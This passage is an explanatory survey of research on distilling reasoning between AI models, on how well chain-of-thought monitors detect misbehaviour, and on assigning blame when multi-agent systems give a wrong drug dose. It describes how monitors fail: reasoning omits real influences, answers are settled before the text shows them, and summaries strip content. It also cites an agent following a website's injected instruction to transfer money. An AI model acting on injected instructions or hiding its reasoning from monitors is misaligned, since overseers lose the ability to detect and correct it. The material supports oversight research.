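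On average, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the sentences in the tested distilled models' output. Teacher sentences were most common early on, when the student analyses the question and plans, and were more common in right answers than in wrong ones. In the two students distilled from DeepSeek-R1, boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers, so some habits that distillation strengthens seem unhelpful.

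Liu and colleagues used this to choose training data. When a teacher had written several solutions to a question, they kept the one with the most teacher sentences. Across four pairs of models, average accuracy was 1.7 to 2.5 points higher than when they picked a solution at random. In the pair they examined more closely, it rose from 56.2% to 58.7%, but keeping the longest solution gave 57.9%, so most of the benefit there may have come from length.

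The labels compare likelihoods and don't establish causes. The original student could often have written a "teacher" sentence too, though it was less likely to. The labels also don't show whether a sentence affected the answer.

A student can also copy its teacher's sentences without copying how it allocates effort. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared the length of models' reasoning with how long people took on the same problems. The average correlation was 0.64 for the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. For six students distilled from it, the average fell from 0.53 before distillation to 0.34 after, so the length of their reasoning became a worse guide to difficulty. Their average accuracy still rose from 85.7% to 90.0%.

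Hu and colleagues conclude that distillation multiplies a student's output by about 2.44 however hard the problem is. That figure compares each model's average number of tokens per right answer before and after distillation, so it can't show what happens on individual problems. The correlations are better evidence, and they suggest that a long rationale from a distilled student is a poor sign that the question was hard for the student.

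### Teachers that already know the answer

A teacher can pass on bad habits even when every answer in the training text it writes is right. Li and Goyal's students learned from correct solutions but still inherited their teacher's weakness at recovering from distractions. The same can happen when the teacher has the answer before it writes the rationale, like the author that took 16 mL from an old record and invented the arithmetic. Developers often create this situation deliberately by showing a teacher the correct answer to a training problem it can't solve and asking for reasoning that reaches it.

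*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* measures how much worse distillation works when the model writing the rationales is shown the answer. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write rationales for 935 mathematics problems, both with and without seeing the answer. They kept only the rationales that ended in the right answer and trained a separate copy of the same model on each set. They then tested both copies on MATH-500, a set of competition problems on which the model had scored 95.2% before this training.

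| What the model writing the rationales received | Student's score on MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 95.1 |
| The answer and a request for reasoning that reaches it | 78.9 |
| The answer and an instruction to derive it first | 90.7 |
| The answer for a final check | 93.7 |

The usual request lowered scores by 16.2 points. Most of the drop came from asking the model to reason towards the answer, since merely showing it the answer lowered scores much less. The drop also grew with difficulty, from zero on the easiest MATH-500 problems to 27.2 points on AIME competition problems.

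In the main experiment, the model trained on its own rationales, so a mismatch between teacher and student can't explain the loss. The effect also appeared with teachers from other companies. A Qwen3-8B student lost 14.8 points when trained on rationales from an Nvidia model and 10.2 points when trained on those from a GLM model.

The harmful rationales tended to state the answer early. The researchers took 438 rationales that did so in the first fifth of the text and deleted only the line where the answer first appeared. The student's score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%. A student trained on rationales for the same problems, written without the answer, scored 94.0%.

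Students also learned to state their answers early. On new problems, the student trained on all the rationales written towards a known answer stated its own answer in the first fifth of the text 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the student trained on rationales written without the answer. This matters to anyone reading the text for the student's reasons, because steps written after an answer can confirm or change it but can't be what first led to it.

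The usual quality filter can't detect the problem, because every rationale ends in the right answer. To detect it, a developer has to know how the teacher produced the text, and an outsider reading a student's rationale usually doesn't know that.

These results seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' 2023 work, where the teacher also had the right answer and the method pushed it to write towards that answer. The difference in tasks probably explains this. The student models in the 2023 work chose between a few options, and the newer study found harm only in mathematics and programming, where the student has to work out the answer, and not on multiple-choice tests, which require little derivation.

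### Reasoning rewritten in the student's style

The leading companies now hide their models' full reasoning, so some developers collect a strong model's answers and have another model write the reasoning. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026), an independent researcher unconnected with *SCOTT*, trained a generator to do this. The generator is a Qwen model that learns to reproduce another Qwen model's original reasoning from a conversation and its answer. A second model, the critic, learns to tell real Qwen reasoning from the generator's, while the generator learns to produce reasoning that the critic classifies as real.

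Wang then gave the generator 5,000 steps from coding tasks completed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. One student trained on Fable 5's answers and the reasoning published with them, and another trained on the same answers and the generator's reasoning. Both started from the same Qwen model with 9 billion weights.

| Reasoning in the training text | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Published with Fable 5's answers | 64.6 | 52.4 |
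| Written by the generator | 68.3 | 59.5 |

Wang suspects that a student learns more easily from reasoning in the style of its own model family. The experiment can't confirm this because the two sets of reasoning differ in more than style, as the paper partly acknowledges. Anthropic normally returns only summaries of Claude's reasoning, so the published text may not have been Fable 5's full reasoning. If it wasn't, the comparison was partly between summaries and complete reasoning.

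The scores also varied a lot during training, and Wang trained each student only once. On HumanEval+, the first student scored 66.5% at one checkpoint, 33.5% at a later one and 64.6% at the end. The final gap of 3.7 points, or six problems, is small compared with those changes. The gap on MBPP+ is more convincing because the second student led at every checkpoint.

To see whether the generated reasoning looked real, Wang asked GPT-6.1 Sol how likely each piece was to have come from the Qwen family. Real reasoning averaged 0.66 and the generator's averaged 0.68. When the critic picked the best of four attempts, the average rose to 0.82. Generated text can't be more genuine than real Qwen reasoning, so the higher score must reflect features that the judge associates with Qwen. The score doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct.

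The generator has the answer before it starts writing, an arrangement that lowered mathematics scores by 16.2 points. It may avoid much of that loss by imitating the search for a solution instead of arguing backwards from the answer, because it learned from reasoning that Qwen wrote before reaching an answer. Nobody has tested this directly. A simple check would be to measure how early the generated reasoning states the answer.

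The generator's text can't show how Fable 5 reached its answers, because the generator had no access to that process. The student may still rely on the rationales it later writes in this style. But an odd step in one of them could come from the generator, the Qwen reasoning that the generator learned from, or the student itself. Fable 5 may have solved the same kind of problem in a completely different way.

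## What monitoring the supplied reasoning can show

People who oversee an AI system often have little evidence of what it is doing beyond the text it produces. A monitor is a person or model that reads this text to judge what the system is doing. The best-known argument for relying on monitors assumes that the same model reasons and acts, so part of the argument fails when two different models do these things.

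### The case for reading a model's reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposes automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag suspicious behaviour, so that developers can block, replace or review the response. Models often write down the wrong action they are about to take. One of the paper's examples is "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

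Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to show some of its thinking. The first is that models sometimes have to write their reasoning down. Nearly all leading systems use a design called the Transformer, in which information passes through a stack of layers in one direction for each token. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then processes it, so a long enough series of dependent steps must go through the text. The second reason is that models tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to, though Korbak and colleagues consider this less dependable.

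The argument also holds only if people can understand the text and the worst harms require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think the second condition is likely true for many severe risks, but they call it an open question.

With two models, the limit on unwritten computation applies to each model separately. If a problem is too hard for the answerer to solve without writing, the necessary steps must be in the supplied rationale or in the answerer's own reasoning, so a monitor can expect to find them only if it has both texts. The assumption about readable text also holds, because a person who can follow the rationale knows what information it gave the answerer.

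A model's tendency to reason in writing helps monitoring much less. If the supplied reasoning includes an intention to cheat, that is evidence about the model that wrote it, but another model decides what to do. The second model may refuse to cheat, or it may misbehave for reasons absent from the text.

A handover can also weaken the reason for trusting a chain of thought more than other text. Korbak and colleagues note that developers train reasoning models mainly on their final answers, so the reasoning may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. But advice written for another model is itself an output, and training may have made it look helpful and harmless. Models also acknowledge hints less often in their final answers than in their private reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that a monitor reading only the answers would miss 55.4% of these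 acknowledgements.

### Three inferences and the records they need

A monitor that has the faulty syrup rationale might try to determine how the author arrived at 16 mL, what information the answerer received, or what the answerer relied on, and each of these questions requires different records.

| | The rationale alone | The answerer's own reasoning | Repeated runs of the answerer with the rationale changed |
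|---|---|---|---|
| What the author was doing | Some evidence, though authors omit influences | None | None |
| What the answerer received | Conclusive, if the record is exact | Partial, where it quotes the rationale | Not needed |
| What the answerer relied on | Very little | Some evidence, with the same risk of omissions | The best evidence, but about answers in general |

The record proves what rationale the answerer received only if it matches the answerer's context word for word. A stored conversation may not match, because some services drop earlier reasoning when the model changes.

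The answerer's own reasoning is sometimes very informative. If the answerer writes "280 + 140 is 420, not 320", it has evidently processed the author's addition. But it may have taken its method from the rationale even if it writes out a new calculation that ends in 21 mL and doesn't mention the rationale.

Repeated runs give the best evidence of reliance, but they have a limit that matters when something has gone wrong in a single case. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use a formula from epidemiology. Let p₁ be the share of runs that give a certain answer when some piece of information is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. Then, if p₁ is larger:

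minimum share of those answers influenced = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

Suppose the answerer reports the correct answer, 21 mL, in 95 of 100 runs with a sound rationale and in 76 of 100 without one. The rationale influenced at least 19 of the 95 correct answers, or 20%. The share may be higher, because the answerer may also have used the rationale in runs where it would have succeeded anyway. This minimum assumes that supplying the rationale doesn't make the answerer more likely to reach 21 mL without using it.

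These runs don't show which of the 95 answers the rationale influenced, so Bürger and colleagues make claims only about a model's responses as a group. Individual answers are easier to attribute when the rationale is faulty. If the answerer reports 16 mL in 60 of 100 runs with the faulty rationale and never without it, the formula gives 100%, and we can attribute each 16 mL answer to the rationale with some confidence.

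### Reasoning that a task requires

In July 2025, Scott Emmons of Google DeepMind and colleagues distinguished reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that merely accompanies the answer. A model may compute the answer to an easy task internally and then write a justification, but on a sufficiently hard task the written steps are part of the computation. According to Bürger and colleagues, the Emmons group attributed earlier failures of monitoring to tasks that didn't require written reasoning.

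*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to measurement. It uses only hard problems that the model solved, so that the reasoning was probably necessary. A language model rates each chain of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage.

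These scores describe what a reader can get from a text, so they are useful for judging what an answerer received. As Emmons and colleagues acknowledge, they don't measure whether the author reasoned that way. They also don't measure whether an answerer used the text.

Whether reasoning is necessary depends on the model as well as the task. A small author might need to write out 28 × 15 and 420 ÷ 20, while a stronger answerer could give the dose immediately. The same rationale would then be necessary for the author and merely accompany the answerer's dose. An experimenter can check this by testing the answerer without the rationale:

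| Result without the rationale | What it implies |
|---|---|
| The answerer is right immediately | It needed no written reasoning |
| It is right only after writing its own reasoning | It needed written reasoning, but not the author's |
| It is wrong either way, but right with the rationale | It needed something in the rationale, perhaps only the stated answer |

An answering model that could have done the task without the rationale may still have used it. But a monitor can no longer conclude that it did on the grounds that it needed to, and has to test this by changing the rationale and checking whether the answer changes.

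Even when a model needs its reasoning to reach the correct answer, that reasoning can leave out important influences. Bürger and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B descriptions of patients and asked it to choose between ten thyroid diagnoses. They deleted one fact at a time and sampled up to 2,000 responses to each version. To make sure the reasoning was necessary, they kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it.

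By the formula above, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and a note about a thyroxine query influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never used either fact. The judge model did not count a mention alone as use, since models often begin by restating all the information given about the patient.

The model may have needed to write out its reasoning for some other part of the task, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, and taken the patient's sex into account separately at the end. To test this, the researchers inserted the missing fact at the point where the model had settled on its answer and left the earlier reasoning unchanged. This reproduced only about 7% of the effect of the patient's sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine note. Most of the influence had therefore come through the reasoning, even though the reasoning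 didn't mention either fact.

An answerer given such reasoning could be affected by a fact the text never mentions, as in Zaman and Srivastava's experiment. The experiments used harmless tasks and open models of at most 31 billion weights. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the influence itself, but they haven't tested this.

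### Answers that are settled before the text shows them

A monitor can also be misled about when a model decided. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from the first part of its reasoning:

- A probe, which is a small trained classifier, used the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text.
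- Forced answering stopped the reasoning and made the model choose an answer.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had only the question and the text. It could decline to name an answer if the reasoning didn't yet indicate one.

On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the three methods improved at more similar rates. The table shows the average difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. A value near zero means they improved at nearly the same rate.

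| | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's eventual answer with more than 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

However, some of R1's expressions of doubt were genuine. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation less than half as often per step in these responses as in the others. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when R1 expressed doubt and when the probe's prediction shifted.

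The gap on easy questions comes partly from the study's design, which let the monitor decline to answer so that it would not simply solve the question itself. Without this option, it would probably have done better early on. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain information that predicts the answer, not that the model has finished deciding. The forced answers are more direct evidence, and they gave a similar result.

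Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The 32% figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. When Qwen3-4B had to pick a software tool, it kept its first choice throughout in 97.7% of cases, but on problems with numerical answers it kept its first answer in only 19.4%.

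In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that a model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. They excluded cases where the model was right without reasoning or where reasoning added little confidence. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4, depending on the task, and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B. For these models, its position depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task.

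They conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no influence on the answer. They tested this on competition mathematics by changing numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when the changes came before it. But when they changed half the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in only 72% of runs, so the later text can still affect the answer if enough of it is wrong.

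In all three studies, the same model wrote the reasoning and gave the answer, so the results apply most directly to the model that writes the reasoning. If that model settled on a dose of 16 mL in its first line, the checks that follow are weak evidence that it considered another dose, and a monitor shouldn't treat them as independent confirmation.

The results don't establish when a separate answerer arrives at a dose. It may do so from the question alone or only after the rationale's last line, and an experimenter would have to force answers from it to find out. Text that made no difference to the author may still be useful to the answerer. For example, a weaker answerer may need the written division to get from 420 mg to 21 mL, even if the author could produce the dose without it.

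A probe of the author's activations has a similar limitation. It might reveal that the author had decided early, but it can't show what the answerer did with the reasoning, because the answerer receives only the words. Probing both models requires access to their activations, which outsiders don't have for closed commercial models.

### Reasoning that a weaker model can use and check

If a strong author's reasoning is hard for weaker models to follow, a cheap monitor may have trouble with it too. Roytburg and colleagues studied this using 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school logic puzzles. Each author's transfer score, the legibility measure described earlier, is the average accuracy of two small models (Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B) over all prefix lengths. If an author's reasoning gets the small models to 30% accuracy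 at every length up to halfway and 90% after that, its score is 60%. The comparison used only problems that all 12 authors had solved.

Author models that were better at the tasks tended to have slightly lower transfer scores. The rank correlation was −0.39, where −1 would mean exactly reversed rankings, and correcting for length hardly changed it (−0.37). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate author, at 81%, but ranked 11th of 12 for transfer, while Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B ranked second with 58% accuracy.

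Kimi-K2-Thinking is a clear exception, since it was the third most accurate author and had the best transfer score. DeepSeek-R1 also did well on both measures. Across the 12 models, the accuracy and transfer rankings have a correlation of only about −0.17, so an author's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its reasoning will help a weaker model. Length is a better guide, with a correlation of +0.68. Longer reasoning tends to leave fewer steps for the reader to fill in.

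Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to act as monitors and judge whether reasoning was correct. Some of the wrong reasoning came from problems that most of the models writing the reasoning had failed. For the rest, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the conclusion. The table shows how closely the writing models' transfer scores tracked Phi-3-Mini's precision, which is the share of flagged reasoning that was actually wrong.

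| | Correlation with precision | After correcting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, inserted errors | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics, natural errors | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Logic puzzles, inserted errors | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Science, inserted errors | 0.77 | −0.09 |

On mathematics, Phi-3-Mini caught more of the errors made by authors with high transfer scores. On the logic puzzles, a high score went with fewer false alarms but not with more errors caught. On science questions, the apparent benefit of a high score disappeared after the correction for length, and with natural errors the correlation was negative (−0.71).

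The researchers attribute the science result to missing knowledge. A small monitor can redo an addition, but it can't derive a chemical fact it never learned. A monitor could catch the dropped carry in the syrup rationale. But if the author had recalled the wrong concentration, the arithmetic would look fine to a monitor that didn't know the right one.

Each correlation is based on only about a dozen authors, and Roytburg and colleagues warn that raising an author's transfer score might not make that author easier to monitor. The score also measures what weak models can do with the text, so even a successful monitor can show only whether the reasoning is sound, not whether the answerer followed it.

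Developers can change how much their models write. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly and rated its reasoning for legibility and coverage. On GPQA-Diamond, the combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that training for shorter reasoning mostly reduced faithfulness but largely preserved monitorability. Reasoning can therefore become a worse account of how a model reached its answer and still be useful for detecting unwanted behaviour.

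The further training in Anwar and colleagues' study rewards reasoning that raises the probability of the model's output more than the model's other reasoning on the same question does. An experimenter could make a similar comparison across two models by measuring how much more probable the answerer's dose is with the rationale it received than with the author's other rationales for the same child.

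### When a third model writes a summary

The studies above used the full reasoning, but users of the leading commercial models get at most a summary. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, includes a first-person sample summary that begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question", which a reader could easily mistake for the reasoning itself. Anthropic has a separate model write its summaries and says they preserve the key ideas, but outsiders can't check this without the original.

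Suppose one model writes the faulty syrup reasoning, a second model receives it in encrypted form, and a third summarises it for the nurse. The summary might be "Calculated the dose from the child's weight, then converted it to 16 mL." This omits the dropped carry, which was in the text the second model received. The summariser might also correct the sum without comment and write 420 mg. The nurse would then see correct arithmetic that neither of the other models had written or received.

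A summary is therefore weak evidence of what the author wrote and of what the answerer received. It is weaker still as evidence of how the author reasoned, because the original text may already have left out some of that reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues excluded closed models such as GPT-5 from their comparison because only summaries of their reasoning were available.

Summaries can also serve purposes that conflict with monitoring. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show raw reasoning to users, because it may contain harmful content or private instructions. In OpenAI's own products, a summariser model reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content. This may be a sensible way to protect users, but it could remove the content a monitor is meant to detect.

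Outside tool use, developers on Anthropic's service can test whether reasoning from earlier turns affects a model's answers by leaving it out. They can't test this by editing the reasoning, which is encrypted, or by editing its summary, which the answering model never receives. For example, a developer could start a conversation with Claude Opus 5.5, continue it many times with Claude Fable 5.1, which can use Opus 5.5's reasoning, and include that reasoning in only half of the runs. A consistent difference between the two sets of answers would show that the reasoning affected them, even though nobody outside Anthropic could read it. If there were no difference, Fable 5.1 might have ignored the reasoning or got the same information from Opus 5.5's visible reply.

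## Who is accountable for the answer

Suppose the nurse gives the child 16 mL of syrup instead of 21 mL, and the child gets worse. The parents could ask which model's output led to the wrong dose, whether anyone acted badly, and who owes them an explanation and compensation. These questions about cause, blame and accountability can have different answers. The author may have caused the error by dropping a carry. The company that built the system may be to blame if it never tested the author's arithmetic. The hospital may owe the parents an explanation and compensation even if it took every reasonable precaution.

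### Why a model can be a cause but not accountable

A model can cause harm in the same way as a faulty thermometer, because causation requires only that the outcome depends on what the model produced. But on most current views, we can blame only someone who could have understood the reasons for acting differently and acted on them. Accountability, the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, requires someone with something to lose. A model can write an apology, but it has no money to pay compensation and no licence to lose. Retraining it may prevent the next mistake, but that is more like repairing a machine than holding someone to account.

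Some philosophers disagree. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial system can be a moral agent without having a mind, if it interacts with its surroundings, acts autonomously and adapts. They would call such a system accountable but not responsible, using "accountable" to mean that it is the source of the harm and a suitable target for correction. That is closer to causation as described here.

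Christian List made a more direct challenge in 2021 by comparing AI systems with companies, which courts and the public hold responsible for what they do even though they aren't human. List tentatively concludes that AI systems could also qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. The comparison works less well for the two syrup models because, unlike a company, they have no assets to seize or officers who can testify. A legislator could require a compensation fund for each model, but a person or organisation would have to pay into it. List also suggests allowing autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or someone has agreed to accept liability. The second option would already work for today's models.

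### When each model would have erred alone

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If correcting the sum in the faulty syrup rationale changes the answerer's dose to 21 mL, the author's slip was a but-for cause. If a different answerer, given the same faulty rationale, checks the addition and reports 21 mL, the original answerer's failure to check was a but-for cause too. The test can't single out one culprit when the harm required both a mistake and a failure to catch it.

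The but-for test has the opposite problem when each model makes the mistake independently. Suppose both models treat 15 mg per kilogram as a daily total and divide it by three, which gives 140 mg, or 7 mL. Each works out the dose separately, and the software reports the lower figure to guard against overdoses. If we correct only one model, whether the author or the answerer, the software compares 21 mL with 7 mL and still reports 7 mL. Neither mistake passes the test, even though together they produced the wrong dose.

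Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with such cases by measuring how close an event came to making the difference. They count an event as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it after some other changes to the situation, subject to conditions that rule out spurious causes. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed, then:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

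An event that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. In the 7 mL case, one change, correcting the answerer's mistake, makes the dose depend entirely on the author's mistake, so k is 1 and the author's degree of responsibility is one half. By the same reasoning, the answerer's is also one half.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the formula with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1, because any of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote could change the result, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. The degrees add up to 6 in the first election and about 1.8 in the second, so they aren't shares of a fixed total and shouldn't be used directly to divide up a compensation bill.

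The result changes if the answerer copied 7 mL from the rationale, even if it would have made the same mistake alone. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Only Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle breaking, though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. Similarly, the mistake the answerer would have made scores 0. The author's mistake scores either one half or 1, depending on whether the analysis may suppose that the answerer avoids a mistake it was bound to make. To assign the degrees, an investigator therefore has to know whether the answerer used the rationale, and can't tell that from the matching figures.

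The measure also fits how people judge responsibility in groups. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted participants' judgments of individual players better than either a simple but-for test or a measure of how far off each player's count was.

### Swapping one model at a time

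An investigator can estimate these degrees by replacing the author alone, then the answerer alone, then both, and checking the dose each time. This table covers cases where the original pair gave a wrong dose and replacing both models corrects it.

| Only the author replaced | Only the answerer replaced | Author's degree | Answerer's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose | Wrong dose | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong dose | Right dose | 0 | 1 |
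| Right dose | Right dose | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong dose | Wrong dose | ½ | ½ |

Who seems responsible depends heavily on the replacement the investigator chooses. Almost any answerer will seem responsible compared with a model that never misses an error. A fairer replacement is one the builder could reasonably have used, but deciding what was reasonable is partly a judgement about blame. The result also depends on the kind of error. In the experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues, the harm from corrupted rationales varied mostly with the author, so replacing the author would often have looked decisive.

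The investigator also has to run the swaps, because a transcript can't show what would have happened otherwise. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history should restore the system to an earlier point, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue. In one of the paper's examples, success per bug was 36.5% for coding agents that inherited earlier agents' code and 58.9% for agents that started from a corrected version.

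Restoring a system exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which a tool sometimes failed at random, then restored several copies of each. The copies of each state always agreed, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when it failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The experiment used no language model, and the final outcomes were the same throughout, so it is only a warning about method. An investigator of the syrup case should first rerun the system without changes to see how often it gives 16 mL. Exact replay may be impossible with commercial models, so each version may need many runs.

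### How well automated methods find the responsible agent

Running swaps for every failure takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried having a language model read the record and name the agent and step responsible. The standard test set, Who&When, was released in 2025 and contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Human experts marked the agent and step at fault in each run. At best, the first methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

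Scores have since improved. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which parts of a run reused earlier parts. A second stage works backwards from the visible failure, moving the blame to an earlier step only if the original record confirms that the error came from there. *CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small Qwen model with 9 billion weights and revises the software around it over ten rounds. The table gives the percentage of culprits that each method named correctly, separately for systems that software assembled and systems that people designed.

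| | Assembled by software: agent | Assembled by software: step | Designed by people: agent | Designed by people: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 reading the raw record | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| Bakish and colleagues, with Claude Opus 5 | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |
| Su and colleagues | 62.2 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 29.3 |

The layout of the record makes a surprising difference to accuracy. When Bakish and colleagues merely grouped each agent's consecutive steps together, Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy on the first kind of system rose from 20.6% to 48.4%. Only 58 of the runs come from the second kind, so each run shifts accuracy there by 1.7 percentage points, and small gaps between methods mean little.

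These methods can only be as good as the labels, and experts often disagree about who is at fault. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 runs. They disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who thinks the agents should have searched the web first blames a different step from one who accepts starting with code. The researchers conclude that there can be several defensible answers to who is at fault, and that earlier tests counted some reasonable answers as wrong.

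A method can also score well against the labels without reading the run. In Naagarajan and Streif's *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a rule that always blamed the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on customer service tasks. In most of these failures the agent had given up, and by convention the label went on the point where it stopped. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance. The rule should do worse on Who&When, where the decisive errors tend to come early, according to *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026).

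*Who&When Pro* avoids human labels by replaying successful runs up to some point and inserting an error, which produced 12,326 failed runs with a known culprit. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, the dataset includes only errors that turned a success into a failure, so every culprit passes the but-for test. This makes the labels more reliable but excludes the harder cases. A mistake that another model would have made anyway can't turn success into failure, so the dataset can't contain a case like the 7 mL dose. The labels also leave out any later agent that should have caught the inserted error, though its failure to do so may have been a but-for cause too.

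Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, score a diagnosis by replaying the failed run instead of using labels. They restore the run to a step that the diagnosing model chooses, replace one action with the model's suggestion, and let the original agent continue five times. They then subtract the success rate from replaying the original action, so that the diagnosing model gets no credit for a lucky second attempt. On 62 failures in a simulated online shop, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, though the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. The score measures whether a repair works, not whether the model found where the error began. In the syrup case, having the answerer redo the addition would repair the dose even though the author made the mistake.

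A method that identifies the right agent about two thirds of the time is useful to an engineer deciding what to inspect first, but it is far too unreliable to settle who should pay for a particular child's treatment.

### What the deployer should have known

Chockler and Halpern treat blame as responsibility weighted by what a person believed before acting. They multiply the probability of each situation the person considered possible by the degree of responsibility the act would have in it, and add up the results. In a firing squad of ten where one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

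Chockler and Halpern also describe a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could reply that the danger is well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high when measured against what the doctor should have known. The same applies to a hospital that deploys the syrup system. Suppose the hospital believed a sales brochure that said the system would cause one wrong dose in 1,000, but a day of testing would have shown one in 50. Its degree of blame per dose rises from 0.001 to 0.02 when measured against what it should have known. The formula omits the hospital's intentions and alternatives, and Chockler and Halpern say that a moral judgement needs both.

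The hospital is like a person relying on someone else's word. If a pharmacist tells a nurse that the dose is 16 mL, we wouldn't normally blame the nurse for believing it, provided the pharmacist was qualified and nothing seemed wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether a listener needs independent evidence that a speaker is reliable or may trust people by default until there is a reason for doubt. Default trust is hard to defend for a language model that nobody has tested on doses, because much of our trust in strangers rests on shared training, professional penalties and the speaker's fear of causing harm.

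A pharmacist who states a dose vouches for it, and the nurse can later hold the pharmacist responsible. An author model that writes "16 mL" makes no such commitment. The nearest equivalent is a promise from the company that supplied the model, such as a stated error rate in a contract. The builder also chose to rely on the author by putting its rationale in the answerer's context. Blame for misplaced trust therefore depends on whether the people who connected the two models had good evidence about both, including how often the answerer rejects a faulty rationale. The nurse's share depends on how easy the dose was to check. Multiplying 28 by 15 and dividing by 20 takes a few seconds, but a nurse with forty patients may have been told to trust the system.

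Everyone involved may have taken reasonable care and still produced a wrong dose. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap, arguing that the makers of learning machines can't fully predict or control what the machines do. Even if nobody is to blame, the parents may still be owed an explanation and compensation, and someone has to provide both.

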